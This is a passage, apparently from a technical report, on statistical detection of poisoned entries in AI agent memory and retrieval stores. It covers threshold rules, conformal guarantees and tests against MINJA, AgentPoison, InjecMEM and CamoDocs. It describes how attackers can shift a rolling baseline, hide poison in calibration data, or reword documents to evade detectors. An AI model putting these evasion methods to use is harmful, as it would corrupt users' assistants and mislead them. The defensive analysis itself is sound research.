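According to *A Meta-level Analysis of Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022), the computation needed to build the trees is proportional to the number of trees, the subsample size and the tree height. The computation needed for scoring is proportional to the number of trees, the number of entries scored and the height. With the default settings, building takes about 100 × 256 × 8 ≈ 205,000 comparisons, and scoring 1,000 memories takes at most 800,000. Computing the distances between all pairs of those memories would take about 192 million multiplications.

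Slanted cuts lose most of this advantage, because a cut that uses all 384 coordinates needs 384 multiplications instead of one comparison. Hariri and colleagues found no appreciable difference in running time, but their data was low-dimensional. Scoring 1,000 memories with 384-coordinate cuts could take about 307 million multiplications. That is still a small job for a modern processor, so speed is little reason to choose one detector over another for a personal store.

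The scores also depend on the random seed, the number that determines which subsamples and cuts the program draws. If a memory's path length has a standard deviation of 2.5 between trees, its average over 100 trees has a standard error of 0.25. This gives a score near 0.50 a standard error of about 0.008, which falls to about 0.003 with 1,000 trees. Experiments by Zheng and colleagues confirm that the error in the average path length falls quickly as the number of trees grows. Their formal guarantee requires far more trees, about 480,000 for 256 entries, to keep the error below 0.5 with 95% confidence.

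An error of 0.008 hardly matters for an entry that scores 0.67 when the rest are near 0.50. It matters more for embeddings, where a difference spread thinly across many dimensions may leave the poisoned and benign scores only about 0.01 apart. Two runs could then flag different memories, especially if the user sets a contamination rate, which makes the program flag a fixed share of the store. Fixing the seed makes the result repeatable but no more accurate. Before deleting anything, a defender can run the detector with several seeds and check whether the same memories score highest each time.

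## Where should the threshold be set?

Because poisoned entries are rare, most flags can be wrong even at a threshold that looks strict. In a store of 1,000 entries with 5 poisoned, a detector that catches 80% of poisoned entries and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones would flag about 54 entries, of which only 4 (about 7%) would be poisoned.

For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could raise only four false alarms, a rate of 0.4%. In general, if a share π of the store is poisoned, the share of correct flags is

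π × detection rate / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate).

### A fixed contamination rate

The simplest rule flags a fixed share of the store. The text-embedding detector in PyOD, a Python library for outlier detection, sets this share (the contamination rate) to 10% by default, according to PyOD's *Text and Image Detectors*. In the store above, that setting flags 100 entries. A rate of 5% flags 50, and at most one in ten of those flags is correct because the store has only five poisoned entries.

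This rule only guarantees how many entries someone will have to review. It flags as many entries in a clean store as in a poisoned one of the same size. The rate also limits detection when poison is common. In the MINJA experiments, at least a fifth of the store was poisoned, so a contamination rate of 10% could have caught at most half of the poisoned entries. The ideal rate is the true share of poisoned entries, which the defender doesn't know. The rule makes more sense as a way to limit reviewing, for example when a user agrees to look at the ten strangest memories each month.

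### Mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation

The second rule sets the threshold at the mean of the benign scores plus κ standard deviations, where κ is often 2 or 3. If the scores are Gaussian, κ = 3 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.13%.

Outlier scores often have a longer upper tail than a Gaussian. For two-dimensional Gaussian data, the squared Mahalanobis distance has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, so a threshold κ = 3 standard deviations above the mean is 8. The share of benign entries above it is e^(−8/2) ≈ 1.8%, about 14 times what it would be if the scores themselves were Gaussian. For a distribution of any shape, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the share is at most 1/(1 + κ²), or 10% for κ = 3.

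When an audit computes the mean and standard deviation from the store it is checking, the same inequality implies that the rule can flag at most a tenth of the entries as more than three standard deviations above the mean. Poisoned entries with high scores raise both the mean and the standard deviation, so a large enough group of them raises the threshold above their own scores.

A defender can choose a lower κ, but this usually causes more false alarms. When Gowda raised the multiplier from 1 to 3 in a test on agent memory, the false-alarm rate fell from 10% to zero, but the detection rate for InjecMEM also fell from 80% to zero.

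### A percentile of a calibration set

Setting the threshold at a percentile requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed. The defender scores a calibration set and uses, for example, the 95th percentile of those scores, as Xian and colleagues did with medical documents. About 5% of new benign entries should then exceed the threshold.

This holds only if the defender fits the detector and calibrates the threshold on different entries, because entries used for fitting tend to score lower than new ones. With a store of 300 memories, the defender might therefore use 150 for fitting and the other 150 for calibration.

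With few calibration entries, the threshold depends on a handful of scores. If the defender sets the threshold at the fifth-highest of 100 scores, the actual false-alarm rate averages 5%, with a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points across calibration sets. With the fiftieth-highest of 1,000 scores, the standard deviation is 0.7 points.

### The conformal rule

Conformal methods turn the percentile into an exact guarantee for small samples. If a detector gives the n calibration entries the scores s₁, …, sₙ and a new entry the score s, the new entry's conformal p-value is

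p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1).

The defender picks a level α and flags the entry if p ≤ α. The guarantee follows from a short argument about ranks:

1. Assume the new entry is benign and comes from the same distribution as the calibration entries, independently of them. Nothing then distinguishes it from the others, so its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking.
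2. If its score is the r-th highest and there are no ties, r − 1 calibration scores are higher, and p = r/(n + 1).
3. The chance that p ≤ α is therefore the number of ranks r with r ≤ α(n + 1), divided by n + 1. This is never more than α.

Ties can only raise p, so they don't break the guarantee that the false-alarm rate is at most α. Without ties, the rate is also at least α − 1/(n + 1) (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025, *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*).

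The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which a new entry gets when it scores higher than every calibration entry. With 50 calibration entries, this is 1/51, or about 2%, so at α = 1% the rule would never flag anything.

| Calibration entries | Smallest possible p-value | False alarms per 1,000 new benign entries at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 91 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 20 |
| 99 | 1.0% | 10 |
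| 999 | 0.1% | 1 |

Other rules for setting the threshold can't avoid this limit without further assumptions. If a defender with 50 calibration entries set the threshold at twice their highest score, the false-alarm rate might well be far below 2%. But the defender couldn't confirm that from the 50 scores alone, because they contain no information about how often benign entries score that high.

The guarantee covers only the false alarm rate. In the store with the penicillin allergy, the rule could meet the guarantee and still flag the allergy note while missing the false bank details. A p-value of 2% also doesn't mean the entry has a 98% chance of being poisoned, since that chance depends on how common poisoned entries are.

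### One user, many entries

A 5% conformal guarantee limits the average false-alarm rate over many possible calibration sets. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) points out that this may not help a user whose only calibration set happens to be an unlucky one. Suppose many users each have 50 calibration entries and choose α = 5%. The detector then flags an entry if at most one calibration score is as high as the entry's, and the average false-alarm rate is 2/51, or 3.9%. Yet about 28% of the users would have a rate above 5%, and about 3% a rate above 10%.

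Bates and colleagues therefore construct stricter p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of users, such as 95%, but using them lowers the detection rate. A simple version is to flag an entry only if it scores higher than all n calibration entries. The probability that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% is then 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 59.

An audit needs far more calibration entries because it tests the whole store at once. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, applied to conformal p-values, keeps the expected share of flags that are wrong below a chosen level q. For m tested entries, the procedure finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at most q × r/m, then flags the r entries with the smallest p-values. Suppose 5 of 1,000 entries are poisoned and q = 10%. To flag exactly those five, the procedure needs each of them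 to have a p-value of 0.0005 or less. That requires at least 1,999 calibration entries, about twice as many as the store contains.

Fisher's method, a common way to combine p-values, can raise too many false alarms when used to test whether a batch contains any poison. It assumes the p-values are independent, but they are dependent because they all use the same calibration set, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. An unlucky calibration set makes many benign entries look unusual at once. Bates and colleagues calculate that when there are three times as many new entries as calibration entries, a Fisher test meant to raise false alarms 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time in large samples.

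A defender may also want to look at the scores before choosing a threshold. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper bounds on the share of flags that are wrong, and these bounds hold for all thresholds simultaneously. The outliers may come from any distribution, but the benign entries must still follow the same distribution as the calibration set.

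### New users and changing interests

New users have almost no memory entries to calibrate with, and even regular users may have few. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who had each had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. They found 2,050 memory entries from 65 of these people, or about 32 for each of the 65. If all 32 are used for calibration, the smallest possible p-value is about 3%, and no entries are left for fitting the detector.

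The benchmark in *Fortunate Recall* (2026) produced 14.5 to 36.9 entries per user per month for 40 synthetic users. If a store grew at those rates, collecting the 99 calibration entries needed for a 1% false-alarm rate would take three to seven months, and collecting the 999 needed for 0.1% would take two to six years.

A developer could borrow calibration entries from other users, but the guaranteed false-alarm rate would then be an average over all users' entries. A network administrator might get far more false alarms than average, because the borrowed entries contain few notes about firewalls. The developer could instead leave the detector off until the user has enough entries, but an attacker's entries would go unchecked until then.

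Older calibration entries also become less representative as the user's life changes. In the synthetic data of *Fortunate Recall*, 18.6% of the recorded attributes changed at least once over about 17 months. Hobbies, the user's city and work schedules were among those that changed most often, though real users may differ. If benign scores are Gaussian and a change of job raises their mean by one standard deviation, the false alarm rate at a fixed threshold rises from 5% to 26%.

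### Moving the baseline on purpose

Defenders usually handle changing interests with a rolling baseline, which they recalculate from recent entries. An attacker can exploit this by planting entries that the detector accepts but that each move the baseline slightly towards the intended attack. For example, someone who wants a false payment instruction to pass might first send several harmless emails about invoices, then some about changed payment terms.

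Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how many entries this takes for a detector that flags anything further than a radius r from the mean. The attacker's best choice is to place each entry at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the attack, which moves the mean by r/n if the mean comes from n entries. The effect depends on whether the detector forgets old data:

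- If it keeps everything, i planted entries move the mean by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, where n is the number of entries at the start.
- If it keeps a fixed window of n entries, i planted entries can move the mean by i/n radii.

When n = 100, an attacker needs about 1,900 entries to move the mean by three radii if the detector keeps old entries, and about 300 if it forgets them. Forgetting old entries reduces false alarms after a genuine change but makes a slow attack much easier.

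These figures assume that the attacker supplies every new entry. Kloft and Laskov show that if the attacker supplies only a share ν, the expected shift cannot exceed ν/(1 − ν) radii, however long the attack lasts, as long as the detector keeps accepting all benign entries. For ν = 10%, that limit is 0.11 radii. Limiting how many memories any one outside source can add to the baseline would therefore help a great deal.

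Kloft and Laskov also found that an attack has much less effect if the detector stops learning when false alarms become frequent. That rule is harder to apply to a personal assistant, because false alarms also become frequent when the user moves house or changes jobs, which is when the detector needs to learn. Their tests used web traffic, and their attacker could place each point precisely. An attacker targeting an agent's memory has less control over where each embedding lands, because they have to write text that the agent will store and may rewrite first.

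### Poison that is already in the calibration set

An attacker who poisoned the memory before calibration can get later entries past the detector without changing the calibration set again. Suppose 3 of 99 calibration entries are poisoned and score higher than all the benign ones. If the attacker later adds a similar entry that scores no higher than those three, its p-value is at least 4/100, or 4%, so it isn't flagged at α = 2%. With a clean calibration set of the same size, its p-value could have been 1%, and it would have been flagged.

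Bashari and colleagues found the same pattern on nine datasets, where contaminated calibration data usually made the detector too cautious, with fewer false alarms than intended and fewer detections. They note that false alarms can instead exceed the intended rate if the outliers score lower than normal data. If 20 of the 99 entries were poisoned memories that looked plausible and scored very low, a 5% level would give a false alarm rate of 5/80, or 6.25%. That is a modest increase, but the detector would also miss those 20 entries and any like them.

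Bashari and colleagues warn that deleting the highest-scoring calibration entries before setting the threshold, to remove poisoned ones, also removes benign ones and raises the false-alarm rate. Suppose all 99 calibration entries are benign and the defender deletes the top 5. A new entry that scores above the remaining 94 gets a p-value of 1/95, or about 1%. But a new benign entry has a 6% chance of scoring that high, because it only has to rank in the top 6 of 100 entries (the original 99 plus itself), so the true false-alarm rate is 6%.

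If a detector recalibrates only on entries it has accepted, its threshold tightens each round and it rejects more unusual but true memories. With a 95th-percentile threshold, the first round excludes 5% of benign entries. The second round sets its threshold from the remaining 95%, which raises the total excluded to about 9.8% of all benign entries, and the third raises it to 14.3%.

Bashari and colleagues instead have a person label the highest-scoring calibration entries, 50 for example, and remove only the confirmed outliers. In their tests, this recovered much of the lost detection rate without the extra false alarms. A user could do the same for a personal store and recognise the penicillin allergy at once. The user might not notice a wrong digit in a supplier's bank details, but that entry probably wouldn't be among the highest-scoring.

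### Separate baselines by user and source

A single threshold can produce very different false-alarm rates for different users, or for different sources of memories. Suppose 90% of an agent's benign memories come from conversations and have a false-alarm rate of 2%, while the other 10% come from email and have a rate of 32%. The overall rate is 5%, as intended, but the agent loses nearly a third of the benign memories from email.

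Giving each source its own baseline fixes this and has a security benefit, because an attacker who can only send emails can't shift the baseline for what the user says in conversation. But it divides the data further. If a store has 240 memories from conversations, 50 from email and 10 from web pages, the smallest possible p-values are 0.4%, 2% and 9% respectively. The sources that outsiders can write to may well have the fewest entries, and an attacker could have written a large share of them.

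Splitting entries by whether their content came from the user, an email, a web page or a tool would be more useful than splitting them by whether the user asked for them or the agent saved them on its own initiative. In the data of Dash, Wu and colleagues, users asked for only 84 of the 2,050 entries, and these came from 25 people, so a baseline for requested entries would have about three per person. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found almost the same proportion in ChatGPT, where the system made 95% of 7,051 memory updates without a request.

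When a source has too few entries to flag them individually, the defender can still test it as a whole. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) notes that ordinary conformal outlier detection needs many calibration points relative to the number of entries tested. The paper's tests determine only whether a batch is contaminated. In simulations with batches of 100 in which 30% of the data were outliers, the best versions nearly always detected the contamination with just 20 calibration points. Such a test can justify distrusting a source, but it doesn't identify the bad entries, and most attacks would need less than 30% contamination.

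### A threshold in real software: mnemo-core

Mnemo is an open-source memory database for AI agents, and its core library, mnemo-core, includes an outlier check on embeddings. As of version 0.4.4, the check stores the mean μⱼ and variance σⱼ² of each of the d coordinates over a set of training records. It then scores a new embedding x by

z = √( average over j of (xⱼ − μⱼ)²/σⱼ² ).

This is a simplified Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between coordinates and divides by the number of dimensions. The check flags the record if z reaches the threshold. The check is off until the developer sets a threshold, and a comment in Mnemo's code gives 3.0 as "a reasonable starting point".

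A cut-off of 3 is much harder to reach here than three standard deviations on a single variable, because z averages over all coordinates. A typical benign record has a z of about 1. To reach 3, a record's squared deviations must average nine times the normal size across all coordinates. A record that lies 20 standard deviations out on one of 384 coordinates and is ordinary on the rest scores only about 1.4.

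With embeddings of length one, the cut-off may be nearly unreachable. Let c be the average cosine similarity between benign memories, and assume that all coordinates have about the same variance. The mean then has a squared length of about c, and benign entries have an average squared distance of 1 − c from it. An entry at right angles to the mean has a squared distance of 1 + c, so

z² = (1 + c)/(1 − c).

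A completely unrelated text reaches z = 3 only if c is at least 0.8. The benign passages that Jiao and colleagues retrieved for single questions had an average similarity of about 0.77, which gives z ≈ 2.8. A store with several topics would have a far lower c, and at c = 0.3 an unrelated text scores only about 1.4. Below c = 0.64, no embedding can reach 3, even one that points directly away from the mean. Unequal variances could change these figures. A developer would do better to score benign records that were not in the training set and set the threshold at a percentile of those scores than to fix it at 3.

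For new agents, Mnemo flags no records as outliers until the baseline has enough samples. The library's tests imply that the minimum is somewhere from 6 to 60. The training step uses the plain mean and variance and doesn't try to exclude suspicious records, so poisoned records already in the baseline widen the normal range.

The check in Mnemo's anomaly module looks up the baseline by agent alone, so it holds an email and a user's own statement to the same standard, although the module's documentation describes the check as "scoped per agent and per source tier". A separate check for phrases such as "from now on, always" is stricter for records from web pages, documents and email.

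### Quarantine or deletion

The right threshold also depends on what happens to a flagged entry. In the store with 5 poisoned entries, deleting all 54 flagged entries removes 4 poisoned memories and about 50 true ones. That is worthwhile only if a poisoned memory does more than 12 times as much harm, on average, as the loss of a true one. A false bank account could easily do that much more harm than losing a memory of a film the user liked. But if one of the true memories is the penicillin allergy, deleting the flagged entries could be more dangerous than keeping them.

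Quarantine makes false alarms less harmful because the user can reverse them. The system keeps the entry but leaves it out of ordinary searches until someone decides what to do with it. Mnemo has functions that mark a record as quarantined, store the reason and list quarantined records in order of creation for review. Reviewing the 54 entries at half a minute each would take 27 minutes.

The agent can't use a quarantined allergy note until somebody reviews it, so the defender could promptly tell the user about flagged entries that concern health or safety. The defender could also show the source of each flagged entry next to its text. A reviewer who sees only "the supplier's bank details have changed" has little evidence to judge it by, but might become suspicious on learning that the note came from an unfamiliar email address.

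If the defender recalibrates with every quarantined entry included, poisoned entries can widen the normal range, but excluding them all would also leave out legitimate memories. The defender can return entries to the baseline once the user confirms them, then compute the threshold with and without the unreviewed entries to see how much it depends on them.

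## How well have these detectors done in tests?

Few studies have tested these detectors directly on agent memory. Of the studies described so far, only Gowda's runs any of the four on the contents of a memory store. It tests one of them, Mahalanobis distance, as well as a simple neighbour distance. None of the studies runs an isolation forest, local outlier factor or DBSCAN's noise label on memories from a real agent, although such tests may exist.

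Developers have started to build such detectors. docs.rs' *mnemo_core/anomaly/mod.rs* describes Mnemo's outlier check as a complement to word-based rules, meant to catch reworded attacks whose embeddings drift away from the agent's usual ones. That is a design goal, and measuring how many attacks the check catches would require a test with known poisoned entries.

For the isolation forest and DBSCAN, the closest evidence comes from document retrieval, where *CamoDocs* tests both against planted documents.

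### Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours on agent memory

Gowda created 1,000 synthetic memories, embedded them with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and added poisoned entries from AgentPoison, MINJA or InjecMEM. The comparison included two detectors that look only at other memories and two that look at users' queries. These are the AUROCs:

| Detector | Compares an entry with | AgentPoison | MINJA | InjecMEM |
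|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Benign memories | 0.420 | 0.694 | 0.452 |
| Distance to 10 neighbours | Benign memories | 0.533 | 0.786 | 0.534 |
| Energy score | Queries | 0.945 | 0.969 | 0.698 |
| Gowda's score | Queries | 1.000 | 0.914 | 0.816 |

Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.420 on AgentPoison, which means that a random poisoned entry had a higher outlier score than a random benign entry in only 42% of pairs. The poisoned entries looked slightly more normal than the benign ones. Flagging the lowest scores instead would raise the AUROC to 0.580 for AgentPoison but lower it to 0.306 for MINJA, and a defender doesn't know which attack to expect.

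The two values below 0.5 may just be noise. If a detector ranks entries at random, each poisoned entry is equally likely to land anywhere among the benign ones, and the AUROC is the average of those positions. With five poisoned entries, its standard deviation is √(1/60), or about 0.13. Gowda's main experiments used 5 entries for AgentPoison, 10 for MINJA and 15 for InjecMEM, but the detection rates in this comparison are all multiples of 20%, so it probably used five per attack. If so, 0.420 and 0.452 are well within one standard deviation of chance, while MINJA's 0.694 and its 0.786 for neighbour distance are 1.5 and 2.2 standard deviations above chance. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because entries from the same attack resemble one another.

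Mahalanobis distance flagged every poisoned entry at the threshold Gowda used, but it also flagged 96.4% of the benign ones. Deleting everything it flagged would leave about 36 of every 1,000 benign memories.

Gowda argues that the detector can't tell poisoned entries from benign outliers because benign memories are so diverse. This could account for the poor ranking, but it can't fully explain the false alarms. The reported setting for Mahalanobis distance is 2.0, presumably two standard deviations above the mean. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 20% of any set of scores can lie that far above its mean, however diverse the entries are. A false-alarm rate of 96.4% therefore means that the tested entries scored much higher than the ones used to set the threshold.

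A covariance matrix estimated from too few entries would produce that difference. Gowda calibrated the query-based detector on 50 benign entries but doesn't say how many the Mahalanobis detector used. If it used the same 50, those entries could vary in at most 49 of the 384 directions. Programmers often make such a matrix invertible by adding a small constant to every variance. Any deviation in the other 335 directions is then divided by that constant, so a new entry scores far higher than the 50 reference entries, and a threshold based on the reference scores flags almost every new entry.

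The threshold may also have caused the false alarms. If the setting of 2.0 was a fixed cut-off on the distance itself, nearly every entry would exceed it, because a typical benign distance in 384 dimensions is about √384 ≈ 19.6. The false-alarm rate is therefore weak evidence against Mahalanobis distance. A fairer test would use several thousand reference entries, or shrink the covariance estimate, and would set the threshold on separate entries.

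The neighbour-distance results give some support to Gowda's explanation. This detector doesn't use a covariance matrix, but its ranking of AgentPoison and InjecMEM entries was also close to chance. Masking can't be the cause, because the detector measured distances only to a benign calibration set, so poisoned entries could not be one another's neighbours. At its threshold, it detected 40% of MINJA entries and none from the other two attacks.

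Even so, using 10 neighbours may have made detection worse. If the 50 calibration entries were spread evenly over the store's seven categories, each category would have about seven, so an entry's tenth-nearest neighbour would usually belong to another category. The score would then be a poor measure of how well the entry fits its own topic. Local outlier factor would have had the same problem with 10 neighbours.

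Xian and colleagues got much better results with medical documents, possibly because questions and reference texts differ in style. Gowda's benign memories were mostly short personal notes on many subjects, and the poisoned entries did not differ from them in any similarly consistent way.

### Comparing new entries with queries

Gowda's own detector uses a query-aware score. For a new entry c and a list of recent queries q, the score is

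s(c) = ½ × (highest cos(E(c), E(q))) + ½ × (average cos(E(c), E(q))).

The score is the mean of an entry's highest similarity to any query and its average similarity across queries. The highest similarity is large for an entry written to match one particular query, and the average is large for an entry that matches many queries moderately well. For example, an ordinary memory with a highest similarity of 0.50 and an average of 0.14 would score 0.32, while a planted entry with a highest similarity of 0.85 and an average of 0.25 would score 0.55.

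The threshold is the mean of the calibration scores plus κ standard deviations. With κ = 2 and a store of 1,000 entries, the threshold was 0.482 for ordinary queries, so the detector would accept the first entry and flag the second.

The energy score, another query-aware method, also rises with similarity when its sign is reversed, as Gowda did:

T × log(sum over q of exp(cos(E(c), E(q)) / T)).

The constant T controls how much the closest query dominates the sum. The energy score had a higher AUROC than Gowda's score on MINJA and a lower one on the other two attacks. With perhaps five poisoned entries per attack, the difference on MINJA is too small to mean much. Both methods did much better than the memory-only detectors on AgentPoison, which suggests that the benefit comes from using queries rather than from a particular formula.

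Gowda varied κ in a smaller store of 200 entries:

| κ | AgentPoison detected | MINJA detected | InjecMEM detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 0–5% |
| 2.0 | 100% | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| 3.0 | 80% | 80% | 0% | 0% |

These detection rates also change in steps of 20 percentage points, and the false-alarm rates in steps of 5. If the false-alarm rates come from 20 benign entries, the true rate could be as high as about 14% even when the measured rate is 0%.

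The results in the AgentPoison column depend on the strong assumption that the recent queries already contain the attacker's trigger phrase. With ordinary queries, the detector caught no AgentPoison entries at any value of κ. The planted text had a similarity of about 0.78 with triggered queries but only about 0.45 with ordinary ones. An entry's average similarity can't exceed its highest similarity, so an entry whose best match is 0.45 can't score above 0.45, which is below the threshold of 0.482.

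In practice, a write-time detector would usually have only ordinary queries to work with, because an attacker can plant the entry before any query contains the trigger. The detector could find the entry in a later audit, once triggered queries have arrived, but by then the agent may have acted on it.

With ordinary queries, the detector caught none of the AgentPoison entries, even though its AUROC was still 0.870. A typical poisoned entry scored higher than most benign ones, but none scored high enough to cross a threshold that almost no benign entry crosses.

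### Setting the threshold with the wrong queries

A query-aware detector also needs suitable queries for its calibration. Gowda set the threshold with four kinds of queries and measured false alarms at κ = 2:

| Queries used to set the threshold | False alarms, AgentPoison test | False alarms, MINJA test |
|---|---|---|
| Same domain | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Half from the same domain | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| Random | 95.4% | 95.4% |
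| Another domain | 97.4% | 97.4% |

Benign memories have little in common with unrelated queries, so their calibration scores are low, which makes the threshold low too. When the detector then compares benign memories with the user's real queries, almost all of them score above the threshold. The AUROC for MINJA was 0.914 in every row, because changing the threshold doesn't change the ranking. For AgentPoison, it fell from 1.000 to 0.822 when half the queries came from elsewhere.

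The choice of queries mattered much more than the number of calibration entries. With 50 entries, the threshold was within 0.03 of its ideal value, and with 500 it was within 0.01. A defender would therefore gain more from collecting a few dozen representative queries than from adding hundreds of calibration entries.

This problem will arise even without an attack when an assistant's user takes on new work. The detector keeps a rolling list of recent queries, so the score of an unchanged memory can rise when the user starts asking about its subject. The program has to rescore the calibration entries whenever the list changes much, or it may reject new memories about the subjects the user now asks about.

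### How reliable the memory results are

The detection rates for Gowda's score differ between tables of the same paper. For MINJA at κ = 2, the rate is 40% in the main comparison of defences and 80% in the comparison with other outlier detectors. For InjecMEM, the rates are 20% and 40%. Gowda attributes the variation to the number of poisoned entries and the calibration method.

Small samples could also explain the difference between the two MINJA rates. The 40% rate is four of 10 entries, and the 80% rate is four of five. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74% for the first rate and from about 28% to 99% for the second, so neither rate is a precise estimate of how well the detector would do against a new set of MINJA entries.

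The false-alarm rates are harder to reconcile. A validation with 20 trials of 1,000 entries found no false alarms at κ = 2, yet the table on calibration queries lists rates of 9.0% and 13.8% for the same κ and store size, with queries from the right domain. Gowda reports a similar range, 8.6% to 13.8%, for the encoder BGE-Large, but the AUROCs listed beside the 9.0% and 13.8% rates match those of all-MiniLM-L6-v2. For a user, a 9% rate would mean 90 false alarms in a store of 1,000 benign entries.

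How well some attacks are detected also depends heavily on the encoder, so a result with one encoder may not hold for another. Across six encoders, the AUROC of Gowda's score stayed between 0.914 and 0.978 for MINJA. For InjecMEM, the AUROC ranged from 0.645 to 0.946 and the detection rate from 0% to 100%.

All the personal memories in these tests were synthetic. One test also mixed 82 Wikipedia passages into the store, but these don't represent what users tell an assistant. Real memories may vary more in length and wording, and many will repeat the user's questions, which would raise the query-aware scores of benign entries. None of the attackers in the detector comparison tried to evade detection.

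The poisoned entries also varied in how much harm they could do. In the store of 1,000, MINJA's entries were retrieved for 14% of targeted queries and InjecMEM's for 7%, so many missed entries would have stayed unused in any given session. But if a user makes five targeted queries per session, each with an independent 14% chance of retrieving a poisoned entry, the chance of at least one such retrieval in four sessions is 1 − 0.86²⁰, or about 95%.

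Gowda simulated 20 agents sharing a store that began with 200 synthetic memories and five MINJA-style entries, and let the agents save retrieved poison as new memories. At κ = 2, the detector missed four of the five original poisoned entries. The poison reached half the agents by step 5 and 90% by step 14, just as it did without a detector. The only measurable benefit was that the agents created 18 further poisoned entries instead of 23. Lowering κ to 1 stopped the spread, but that setting also flagged 10% of benign entries in the threshold test.

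### An isolation forest on five search results

*CamoDocs* presents an attack that avoids copying the target question into its documents and changes some of their words to move their embeddings further apart. The researchers tested it on three question-answering datasets with 1,000 questions each, planting ten documents per question. They compared it with PoisonedRAG, which also plants ten, and with PIA and CorruptRAG, which each plant one. PIA hides an instruction in the document, and CorruptRAG uses a short text that presents the false answer as updated information.

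The search returned five documents per question. The defence then built an isolation forest from those five embeddings and always deleted the two with the highest outlier scores. The remaining three went to a language model, here Llama-3.1-8B. These are the shares of questions for which the model still gave the attacker's answer:

| Attack | Planted documents per question | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
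|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 10 | 61.6% | 64.7% | 58.7% |
| PIA | 1 | 50.3% | 27.6% | 26.9% |
| CorruptRAG | 1 | 53.2% | 27.2% | 20.1% |
| CamoDocs | 10 | 76.1% | 41.7% | 24.5% |

The paper gives no success rate without a defence. The closest substitute is the rate with a perplexity filter, which removes text to which a language model assigns a very low probability. CamoDocs succeeded 75.9% of the time on HotpotQA with that filter, so the isolation forest seems to have made no difference.

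The forest had almost no chance of succeeding in that test. On HotpotQA, 94.1% of the documents returned for CamoDocs questions were poisoned, or about 4.7 of every five. The rule allowed only two deletions, so even a perfect detector would have failed. If all five documents were poisoned, for example, deleting two would leave three poisoned documents and no genuine ones. Deleting more wouldn't have helped much, because there was hardly any genuine evidence to keep.

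The attacks with one planted document are a better test of the ranking. If an isolation forest works at all on five embeddings, it should work best on a lone unusual one. But deleting two of five documents at random would also remove the poisoned one 40% of the time. This gives a rough standard for comparison:

- **HotpotQA.** CorruptRAG succeeded 85.5% of the time with the perplexity filter, and 5.5% with a defence that removes documents containing the question. Random deletion should therefore leave a success rate of about 0.6 × 85.5% + 0.4 × 5.5% ≈ 53.5%. With the isolation forest, it was 53.2%.
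- **MS MARCO.** The same attack succeeded 59.3% of the time when a language model screened each document, and 9.0% when the defence removed documents containing the question. Random deletion should leave at least about 39%. With the isolation forest, it was 20.1%.

By this estimate, the forest did no better than chance on HotpotQA but clearly beat chance on MS MARCO. The estimate assumes that deleting benign documents doesn't affect the answer and that the weaker filters had little effect on CorruptRAG. *CamoDocs* attributes the forest's success against PIA and CorruptRAG to these attacks' short templates, whose embeddings are easier to tell apart from those of benign documents.

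Changing the language model made little difference to CamoDocs on HotpotQA. Its success rate against the isolation forest was 75.7% with GPT-5.4-mini and 72.2% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Changing the search encoder to OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 had more effect, lowering the rate to 49.1%. A language model judged whether each attack had succeeded. Human annotators checked 100 of the isolation-forest cases and counted 72 successes, compared with the model's 75.

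Few of these numbers carry over directly to memory. A single poisoned entry in a personal store can't fill the search results the way ten documents written for one question can. The test also leaves out the more promising design, which builds the trees from the whole store.

### DBSCAN when clusters are the target

The DBSCAN test in *CamoDocs* used a modified version of TrustRAG, a defence for document retrieval. TrustRAG normally splits the search results into two groups with k-means and removes a group if its members are too similar, by default above a cosine similarity of 0.88. It then removes documents that conflict with what the language model already knows. The researchers replaced k-means with DBSCAN and tried six radii on HotpotQA:

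| ε | Documents labelled noise | Average similarity within clusters | CamoDocs success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | No clusters | 37.0% |
| 0.60 | 99.9% | 0.43 | 39.3% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 0.38 | 37.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% | 0.27 | 38.5% |
| 0.90 | 98.7% | 0.20 | 38.0% |
| 1.00 | 94.8% | 0.06 | 39.1% |

This defence used DBSCAN to delete tight clusters and keep noise points, whereas an outlier detector would delete the noise points. No cluster was tight enough to trigger a deletion at any radius. Deleting the noise points instead would have removed 95% to 100% of the search results, including benign documents, so the test doesn't support either rule.

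CamoDocs succeeded less than 40% of the time when TrustRAG used DBSCAN, compared with about 76% with the isolation forest. At ε = 0.50, DBSCAN found no clusters to delete, so the reduction must have come from other parts of TrustRAG, probably the step that compares documents with the model's own knowledge. With TrustRAG's original k-means clustering, the success rate was 29.1%.

The range of radii may also have been too low. With the encoder TrustRAG uses for clustering, the CamoDocs documents had an average cosine similarity of about 0.84, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.56 between embeddings of length one. Most of them should therefore have joined a cluster at ε = 0.60. Almost none did, which suggests that the program rescaled the embeddings first. For example, if it subtracted the average of the five results from each embedding and scaled the differences to length one, typical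 distances would be near √2.5 ≈ 1.58, well above the largest radius in the test.

A value of ε copied from another system could therefore fail even with the same encoder, if the two programs scale the embeddings differently.

### What deleting clusters costs

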